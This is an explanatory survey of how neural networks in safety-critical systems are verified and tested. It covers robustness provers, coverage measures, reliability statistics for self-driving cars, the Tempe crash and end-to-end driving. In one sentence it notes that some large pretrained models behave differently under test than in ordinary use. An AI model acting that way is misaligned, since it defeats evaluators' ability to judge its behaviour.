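Progress on ACAS Xu has been large. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit of 116 seconds each, though some of the gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

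A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 problems, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) observes that robustness provers are limited either in the number of neurons they can handle or in the number of inputs that may vary.

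A tool also solves a problem when it shows that the network fails. All 36 solutions for the traffic-sign networks were image changes that altered the label, and no tool proved any of those networks robust around any test image. Of the 186 problems for ACAS Xu, 47 ended in a violation.

Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. That figure is weak evidence about the chance of proving something useful about a real network. Almost a third of the problems came from a single set of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that set, it solved 91%. The people who proposed the problems also chose how far the pixels could change, and for some sets they removed images that simple methods could already handle.

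Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) into ten classes. The last column shows the share of images for which the prover established that the network gives the correct label despite any change up to the stated size.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Correct label | Proved correct |
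|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% |

For the smaller change, widening the network made it slightly more accurate but harder to analyse. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the prover ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wider network, compared with 7% for the standard version.

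Some of the provers give wrong answers. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. But that set would rarely expose a false proof, because its creators had removed most of the cases with known violations, and ACT gave ten faulty answers on other sets. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no faulty answers in the main track. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An engineer citing any of these proofs in a safety case would have to justify trusting the prover. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that can be checked separately.

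Rounding also casts doubt on proofs, because many provers reason about exact arithmetic while computers round their results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee its results.

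### Robustness around one image

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness, which rules out adversarial examples near a given image. Goodloe defines it as follows. A network N is robust at an image x₀, within a distance δ, if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

This property is popular partly because it is one of the few that can be stated precisely for an image network. It requires only that the network give x₀ and similar images the same label, not that the label be correct, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in all of them still counts as robust at x₀.

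The property also covers very little of what a camera sees. One set of competition problems, MetaRoom, involves moving an indoor robot's camera, which is closer to real use than arbitrary pixel changes. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. SMIRK's operational design domain allows speeds of up to 70 km/h. At that speed, a car whose camera takes 30 images a second travels about 65 centimetres between frames, so a proof for one frame gives almost no assurance about the next.

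Some researchers have tried to bring back physical inputs. In a set of problems about taxiing aircraft, one network generates a camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network steers from the image. Joining the two gives a network with only four inputs, and researchers can then check whether the steering command stays within a given range for every position in some region. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a violation in the other. These results hold only for images that the first network can generate, so if it never produces a wet runway at sunset, the proof does not cover one. Engineers must find some other way to show that the generated images represent what the real camera will see.

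The controllers with safety certificates come closest to a proof about a whole system. The prover must show that every state in a controller's certified region respects the safety limits, and that the controller never takes the system out of that region in one step. If both hold, the system stays safe for any number of steps, by the same inductive argument that Rushby used for grocery bags. The joined network includes a model of how the system moves, so the conclusion depends on that model. Of the 12 problems, six ended in a proof and six in a violation.

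### What coverage means for ordinary code

When engineers cannot prove a program correct, they test it and measure how much of its structure the tests exercise. For the most critical aircraft software, the guidance document DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must produce both outcomes of every decision in the code, make each condition within a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

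Suppose a program brakes if a pedestrian is in the path (A) and the time to collision is under four seconds (B), or if any obstacle is within ten metres (C). The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The decision changes within each pair, so each condition affects the decision.

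Coverage is useful here because the tests come from the requirements. If the tests never make C true, either the engineers forgot a test, the requirements omit something the program needs, or the code does something nobody asked for. Coverage therefore helps engineers show innocuity, which means that parts of the program without a requirement do no harm.

The same measure gives almost no information about a neural network. The code for a layer is a loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, s) to each sum s. Its main decision is whether s is positive. A single image produces thousands of sums, typically some positive and some negative, so it can exercise nearly all the code. A good detector differs from a useless one in the values of its weights, which the program reads as data. Retraining SMIRK's detector to recognise wheelchair users, for example, would change its weights without changing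 its code.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement in *DeepXplore* (2017). Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's nodes that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = (nodes whose output exceeds t in some test) / (all nodes)

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's nodes that the tests activate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage, which counts the lines of a program that the tests have run. *DeepXplore* found it more informative than code coverage. The full standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the nodes in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third. *DeepXplore* also used a search procedure to alter images so that they activated more nodes and made several networks disagree. When networks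 disagree about an image, at least one is wrong.

Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. One, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs that each node produced during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. For example, if a node's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five sections. Boundary coverage counts how often tests push nodes' outputs outside their training range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes measures, modelled on MC/DC, that check whether a change in the sign of one node can by itself change the sign of a node in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that calculates all these measures and applied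 it to several image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for autonomous systems.

The two-node network from earlier shows why high coverage may mean little. Suppose training went slightly wrong, and the second node computes max(0, 2x − 1) instead of max(0, x). The correct output is still 0 everywhere.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

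Between them, the first two tests turn each node on and off, and both give the right answer. Yet the output is wrong for every x between 0 and 1. Testing every combination of on and off nodes would have exposed this fault, because the output is wrong whenever h₁ is on and h₂ is off. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each node, as it does for provers.

Experiments have also cast doubt on these measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. Robustness to small changes is only one kind of quality, so this result alone does not show that coverage is unrelated to every kind of fault. Bensalem and colleagues argue more generally that coverage measures copied from software testing may have no relation to the property an engineer wants to test, because a neuron lacks the clear meaning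 of a program variable. Goodloe considers it easy to activate every neuron but "not very meaningful".

MC/DC does not guarantee correct code either, and a faulty formula can pass all four tests in the braking example. But when MC/DC shows that a condition is uncovered, engineers can examine it and ask which requirement it serves. If a test set leaves 16% of a network's nodes inactive, nobody can say which requirement the tests have missed. Engineers can collect more images until those nodes activate, without learning whether the images matter for safety.

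Some coverage measures may be more useful for finding unusual inputs than for deciding when to stop testing. Boundary coverage identifies images that push node activations outside the range seen in training. Surprise adequacy, a related measure by Kim and colleagues, estimates how likely an input is given the training data and resembles Bishop's novelty detection from 1994.

### Tasks that a small network can still do

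These limits do not rule out neural networks in critical systems. Goodloe argues that developers should concentrate on tasks for which they can write a specification that engineers can build and test against. His examples are collision avoidance, and fuel management on aircraft, where a network might need much less computing power than conventional software.

The competition results suggest a few more such tasks. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts as a realistic case for future aircraft. These networks take measurements from several sensors over time, so they have hundreds of inputs, but every input has a physical meaning. Engineers can require that the estimate move in the right direction when certain readings change, or that it stay within a given range under given conditions. Another set of networks predicts how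 to run a power grid, and the prover checks whether the predictions could exceed limits on voltage or power flow by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 power-grid problems. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the ACAS Xu proofs in commercial software, so such proofs no longer require a research laboratory.

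In most of these cases, the network does something conventional software could already do, but faster or with less memory. For perception, by contrast, developers use deep networks because they have no effective conventional program. Goodloe hopes that mathematicians will one day extract usable specifications from large datasets by studying the shape of the data, but he describes this as basic research that will take time to reach industry.

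## How much testing can prove when the design cannot be inspected

Engineers can run a neural network and count its failures even if they cannot interpret its internals, specify its task or prove much about its outputs. But when failures must be extremely rare, confirming that they are takes a very large number of trials.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Before testers claim that the true failure rate is below p, they want a system with rate p to have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

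(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, because ln(1 − p) is about −p and ln 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 would take about 3,000 detections in a row without a miss. The 95% confidence means that an inadequate system would probably have failed the test, not that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

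In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, and a single death on the way would make it longer. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for less serious events and more demanding claims:

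| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate (no events during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of showing it.

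For an aircraft system allowed one failure in a billion hours, the rule gives three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Two papers from 1993 showed that this limit applies to life-critical software of any kind. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini) reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument.

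Both papers also examined ways around the limit. One is to fix each fault that testing finds and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In Butler and Finelli's example program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini added that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be than the old one.

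Another idea is to run two separately developed versions side by side. In experiments, two versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than they would be if their failures were independent. With independent failures, testers could measure each version's failure rate and multiply the two. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. The adversarial examples that fooled two separately trained networks suggest that deep learning has the same problem.

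### Where earlier systems got their confidence

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free test says about the future if the assessor knows nothing else about the system. They found that after n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

n / (n + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe the system run that long without failing.

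Engineers certify aircraft software without such tests because they have reviewed the design, traced the code to its requirements and sometimes proved parts of it correct. This evidence gives them some confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault. A program without faults will not start to fail after a billion hours, so the evidence also applies to periods too long to test.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose assessors are 95% sure before testing that a program has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

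(0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(n + t))) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn))

The assessors do not know λ, so they use whichever value gives the lowest answer. That value is intermediate, because a fault with a high λ would probably have shown up already and one with a very low λ would probably stay hidden. The table gives the result for t = 10n with different degrees of prior confidence.

| Confidence before testing that there is no fault | Chance of another 10n hours without failure, at worst |
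|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the rule of thumb that, given strong prior confidence in a system, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. They combine this rule with gradual deployment. Because few copies of a new system are in service in its first year, it might need only 100,000 safe hours that year, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support. The first year's operation then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on.

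As the table shows, most of the assurance comes from the prior. An assessor who starts at 95% ends at 96%, so the result depends heavily on whether the 95% was justified. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it often was. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% therefore takes 18 successes in a row on similar projects. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) still found that expensive analyses claiming extremely improbable accidents were often wrong.

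The limit therefore applied in part to earlier software too. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even the combined evidence fell well short of what the most critical systems required, and they repeated the basic conclusion in 2011. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the safety record of certified airliners justifies confidence in them. That record supports the methods used to build airliners, and those methods all depend on people understanding the design.

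### What confidence a deep network can earn

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that systems based on machine learning may not qualify for this kind of inference, because the usual sources of prior confidence are missing. It is also implausible to start from the possibility that a network has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that software for self-driving cars will have faults.

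A more modest prior is that the failure rate is probably below some target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assume that a company has aimed for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that assessors believe with probability θ that it succeeded. Let ε be the target rate and p the human rate. In the worst case, a company that missed the target has built a car that only just fails to match human drivers. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are, the odds must be 19 to 1 in favour of the good car after n miles without a death:

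θe^(−εn) = 19(1 − θ)e^(−pn), so n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If θ is 90%, the cars need to drive 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 50%, they need about 273 million, almost exactly what they would need with no prior, and if θ is 10%, they need 476 million. A prior therefore reduces the testing needed only if the assessors already think the car is more likely than not to be a hundred times safer than a human driver.

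The reduction in required miles also depends on there being no deaths during testing. After one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even when θ is 90%, while the classical method requires 243 million.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prior of 90% could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. Most of the confidence in the car would then come from its conventional parts.

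*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related way to justify prior confidence in the network itself. It divides a network's error into three parts. The first comes from the task, since people may disagree about what an image shows, and no classifier can avoid it. The second is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best one that the chosen architecture can represent. The third is the gap between that one and the network that training produced. Careful work on the architecture and the training should narrow both gaps, and proofs of robustness can add evidence. In principle, assessors could turn all this into a prior.

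For conventional software, the prior should reflect how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. No comparable records exist for deep networks, so assessors using the proposal have to judge how much confidence a given training procedure or robustness proof justifies. They should be cautious, because robustness proofs cover tiny changes to particular images, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained in the same way differed widely in accuracy on pixelated images.

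### Do the test miles resemble the miles to come?

All of these calculations assume that the test is a fair sample of future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software reliability can be defined only for a particular environment. For a car, that environment includes the weather, the traffic and the condition of the camera. Driving millions of dry miles in one city gives little evidence of how the car will perform in snow in another. The earlier experiments on unfamiliar cameras show that differences a human driver would hardly notice can change a network's accuracy. Some large pretrained models also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

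The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty consecutive miles on the same motorway, in the same light and behind the same lorry, contain much less information than sixty miles drawn at random from a year's driving, but the rule counts both as sixty trials.

Even a record of failures can mislead an assessor if it omits the kind of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. Like SMIRK, the monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. In the paper's example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to guess how many were dangerous. The paper shows that such logs can lead to overconfident claims,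 even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Classifying each of the monitor's decisions is hard. When the monitor allows a movement, engineers can watch what happens next, but when it brakes and nobody is hurt, they cannot observe whether the braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other drivers might have reacted, and the answer depends on their model of those drivers.

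### One release to the next

The other assumption is that the system does not change. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but noted that it assumes both the car and the way people use it stay constant. Developers of learned systems routinely break this assumption because they correct mistakes by retraining.

Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles without a death between retrained releases, about 7% of the 275 million miles it needs. If each release has to start again from zero, its 20 million miles can show only that the death rate is below 3/20,000,000, or 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly 14 times the human rate. If all the evidence carried over, the fleet would reach 275 million miles during its fourteenth release.

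How much evidence from the old version should carry over to the new one depends on how sure the assessors are that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated this for a version A that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers, given a prior of 90%. The table shows how much further its successor, version B, must drive without a death to support the same claim.

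| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Additional miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the example, a doubt of 1% requires extra driving equal to almost a whole interval between releases, and a doubt of 20% requires more than eight intervals. With 20% doubt, version B needs more miles than version A did, because A had the benefit of the 90% prior, whereas B has only the weaker assumption that it is probably no worse than A.

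More evidence about A does not always reduce the mileage B needs. After an enormous number of safe miles, A might be so safe that someone with a small doubt about the change could still find it plausible that B is much worse. The mileage required for B then starts to rise again.

Conventional engineers can often justify high confidence because they change one part at a time. Littlewood and Strigini describe a manufacturer that replaces the weakest component of a trusted design, tests the new component separately, and concludes that the whole has improved. A developer who changes the brake controller in a modular car and leaves the detector alone can argue the same way. This argument does not work for retraining the detector, because retraining may change every weight, and a better average score does not rule out a new weakness. Developers can rerun old tests and replay situations in which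 earlier versions failed, perhaps under a plan for changes agreed with a regulator in advance. The test driving required differs by 150 million miles depending on whether such checks justify 99% confidence or 80%.

### What fleets can show on the road

Crashes and injuries happen often enough for real driving to provide useful evidence. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. Kalra and Paddock report that Blanco and colleagues compared this record with human driving and found that the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but that there was too little mileage to compare injuries or deaths.

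By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. At the human rates in the table above, that distance would produce about 15 reported injuries and 0.2 deaths. If a fleet had only three or four reported injuries over that distance, there would be a real case that its injury rate was lower than that of human drivers. Having no deaths would not make a real case for a lower death rate, because average human drivers would also have about an 80% chance of covering 20 million miles without one. Driverless fleets have since gone much further, but even over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths.

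Comparisons with human drivers are also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, whereas a company testing driverless cars may record every scrape. Counting unreported crashes raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, so the choice of figure alone can make a fleet look twice as safe. The national death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, and leaving them out lowers the rate and so sets a stricter standard. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected people better. A fair comparison would use similar roads, vehicles and years.

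Some analysts have tried to get more evidence from limited mileage by counting disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver takes over. Disengagements are much more frequent than crashes, and their rate often falls as a system improves. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning tests but reject extrapolating it to support a safety claim. A car that needs fewer interventions is not necessarily less likely to kill someone in the situations where it still needs them.

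### Simulated miles

Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 36 times the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing as supplements to road tests, but they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method.

When computing is cheap, the number of trials is no longer the main constraint. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is accurate and whether the program that judges each result is correct. If there is a 5% chance that a simulator leaves out something that matters, a perfect record in it cannot by itself justify much more than 95% confidence, however many miles it covers.

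Testers can also use simulators to focus on dangerous situations. Most real miles are uneventful, so testers may have pedestrians step into the road 1,000 times as often as they really do and then divide the resulting failure rate by 1,000. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the testing needed. But testers must know how often people really step into the road, and the estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario testing still needs firmer statistical rules for deciding when to stop and for judging how much risk remains and how closely the simulation matches reality.

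How well a simulator can be checked depends on what it has to reproduce. In the F-15 project, engineers compared the aircraft's simulated motion with its motion in flight, and the two matched closely. Only a few quantities mattered, and they were related by physics. A simulator for a camera-based network must produce images that affect the network as real ones would. People cannot confirm this by looking at the images, because changes too small to see can reverse a network's answer. SMIRK's developers trained and tested it entirely on simulated pedestrians, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform with a real camera.

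Testers can avoid artificial images by replaying recordings from real drives, but only until the new software drives differently from the car that made the recording. If it brakes half a second earlier, every later frame shows the road from the wrong position, and any pedestrian in the recording still reacts to the car that braked later. From then on, testers need to model both what the new car would see and how people would react to it.

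## End-to-end driving systems, from 2016: assurance without separable parts

Engineers can test a separate pedestrian detector on recorded drives because it only identifies what is in each image, and its output does not affect the next image. An end-to-end system has no separate detector, since one network turns sensor data into steering, so testers have to judge the driving as a whole. They also lose several other methods that depend on dividing the software into parts.

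### What separate parts make possible

Modular assurance starts by dividing a requirement on the whole car among its parts. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) must stop for a pedestrian. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. If the detector takes half a second to report the pedestrian and the planner takes another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers 14 metres before it starts to brake. The detector must therefore be able to detect pedestrians 43 metres away. The detector, the planner and the brakes now each have their own requirement, and different teams can test them.

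Each boundary between parts also needs an interface contract. For example, the detector might have to send the planner each pedestrian's position ten times a second, accurate to half a metre. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each part individually, provided that the part meets its specification. A learned detector may have no complete specification, because it is difficult to define a pedestrian. Modular design confines that difficulty to the detector, so engineers can still use conventional methods to assure the planner and brakes.

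Boundaries between components can also stop faults from spreading. If the detector reports a pedestrian moving at 300 km/h, the planner can reject the report and slow down. A fault in the camera software need not affect a second channel that uses radar to detect the same obstacles.

### How investigators traced the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained a log of how the software had classified her and where it had expected her to go:

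| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
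| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the log shows that each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane, but it ignored those positions whenever the class changed. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

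When the software finally predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres away and needed almost 27 metres to stop at its braking limit of 7 m/s². The software then suppressed braking for a second, in case the alarm was false. Another rule prevented hard braking if it would only reduce the impact and not avoid the collision. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, partly because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's. The safety driver was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone.

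Several of these causes had a specific repair. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was the developer's own simulation, and the new version included other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one repair.

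Although modular design did not prevent the crash, it let investigators identify the rule that had discarded the pedestrian's track, and engineers could change that rule. The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its safety culture, which no software architecture would fix.

### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

End-to-end driving is older than deep learning. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described a network from the late 1980s that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took a camera image of 30 × 32 points, a laser range-finder image of 8 × 32 points, and one number for whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. The network had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden nodes, 46 outputs and about 37,000 parameters. Of the outputs, 45 represented directions of travel from sharp left to sharp right. It learned from 1,200 artificial road pictures.

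Pomerleau could still partly interpret the network. He printed the weights of one hidden node as a picture and found that the node responded to a road in either of two positions. When he trained the network on roads of varying width, the hidden nodes responded to road edges instead. The van followed a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace, so anyone nearby had plenty of time to react to a wrong output.

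Nvidia tested the idea on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters, trained on images from about 72 hours of human driving. Its single output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The designers meant the first layers to extract features and the last ones to steer, but found they could not make a "clean break" between the two. On a typical local drive, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, a driver had to take over about once every five minutes.

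Even this network had limited control of the car, since ordinary adaptive cruise control set the speed and a safety driver was always ready to take over (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*). By 2020, the system, now called PilotNet, used one camera to produce a planned path and drove about 500 km on highways between takeovers.

Researchers then trained more of the driving task jointly. UniAD, published in 2023, detects and tracks objects, maps the road, predicts movement and plans a path, with all these functions organised around the final plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that end-to-end systems do have internal structure, and that they are end-to-end because training shapes this structure to serve the driving.

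Commercial developers followed. In 2024, Tesla gave customers a version of its driver-assistance software that it described as end-to-end. The British company Wayve uses a single network for perception, planning and control in its AV2.0 system. The newest research designs are vision-language-action models, which take images and text and produce driving actions, often with a written explanation. One, SimLingo (2025), builds on a language model with roughly a billion parameters and drives in a simulator.

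ALVINN already had no interface between perception and steering. Its successors are too large for anyone to examine node by node, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN, and they also control speed, lane changes and when the car gives way in traffic.

In Nvidia's early work, engineers had to find faults without separate parts to inspect. A test robot kept drifting off a path after a few tens of metres. The engineers guessed that the robot had learned from its training images to recover from being too far left or right, but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated images, and the robot stayed on the path. Later, they tuned a car for a demonstration in Las Vegas during a rainy spell. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the fencing and banners around the course changed. Retraining on new images fixed both problems. In all of these cases, the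 engineers had no log of the step that had gone wrong.

### Two sensors, one network

Joint training also weakens the argument from redundancy. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million. Now suppose that both channels pass through a shared network, which causes some of the misses in each. Let p be each channel's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from the shared network and so affect both channels at once. The joint miss rate is

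βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both channels miss the same object about 1 time in 10,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of one channel's misses are shared by the other, adding the second sensor makes the system ten times better than one channel alone, instead of a thousand times better. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 1 in 1,000 objects. Testers would have to count joint misses, and they would need about three million objects without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

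Modular cars can also have common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or two detectors trained on similar images. But an end-to-end network shares components by design, because its layers combine data from all the sensors. ALVINN's camera and range finder both fed the same 29 hidden nodes. When Pomerleau replaced the range-finder input with a constant image that showed no obstacles, he noticed no loss in driving performance, so the van effectively relied on its camera alone to follow a road. He expected the range finder to matter more off-road, where the vehicle would have to avoid obstacles.

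### Readable outputs that may not control the car

Systems like UniAD produce lists of objects and maps that people can read, which might seem to restore what investigators had in Tempe. Whether they do depends on how these outputs are connected to the plan. Let z be the network's internal features and o = A(z) the list of objects it displays. There are two simple ways to produce a plan:

plan = B(o) or plan = B(z)

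In the first design, the planner receives only the list, so a pedestrian missing from the list explains a failure to brake. In the second, the list is a by-product, so it may include a pedestrian who has no effect on the plan or omit one for whom the car stops. A planner that receives both o and z is harder to judge, because it may use the list on some roads and not on others. Engineers can test this by deleting a pedestrian from o. If the plan stays the same, the list did not determine the plan in that scene.

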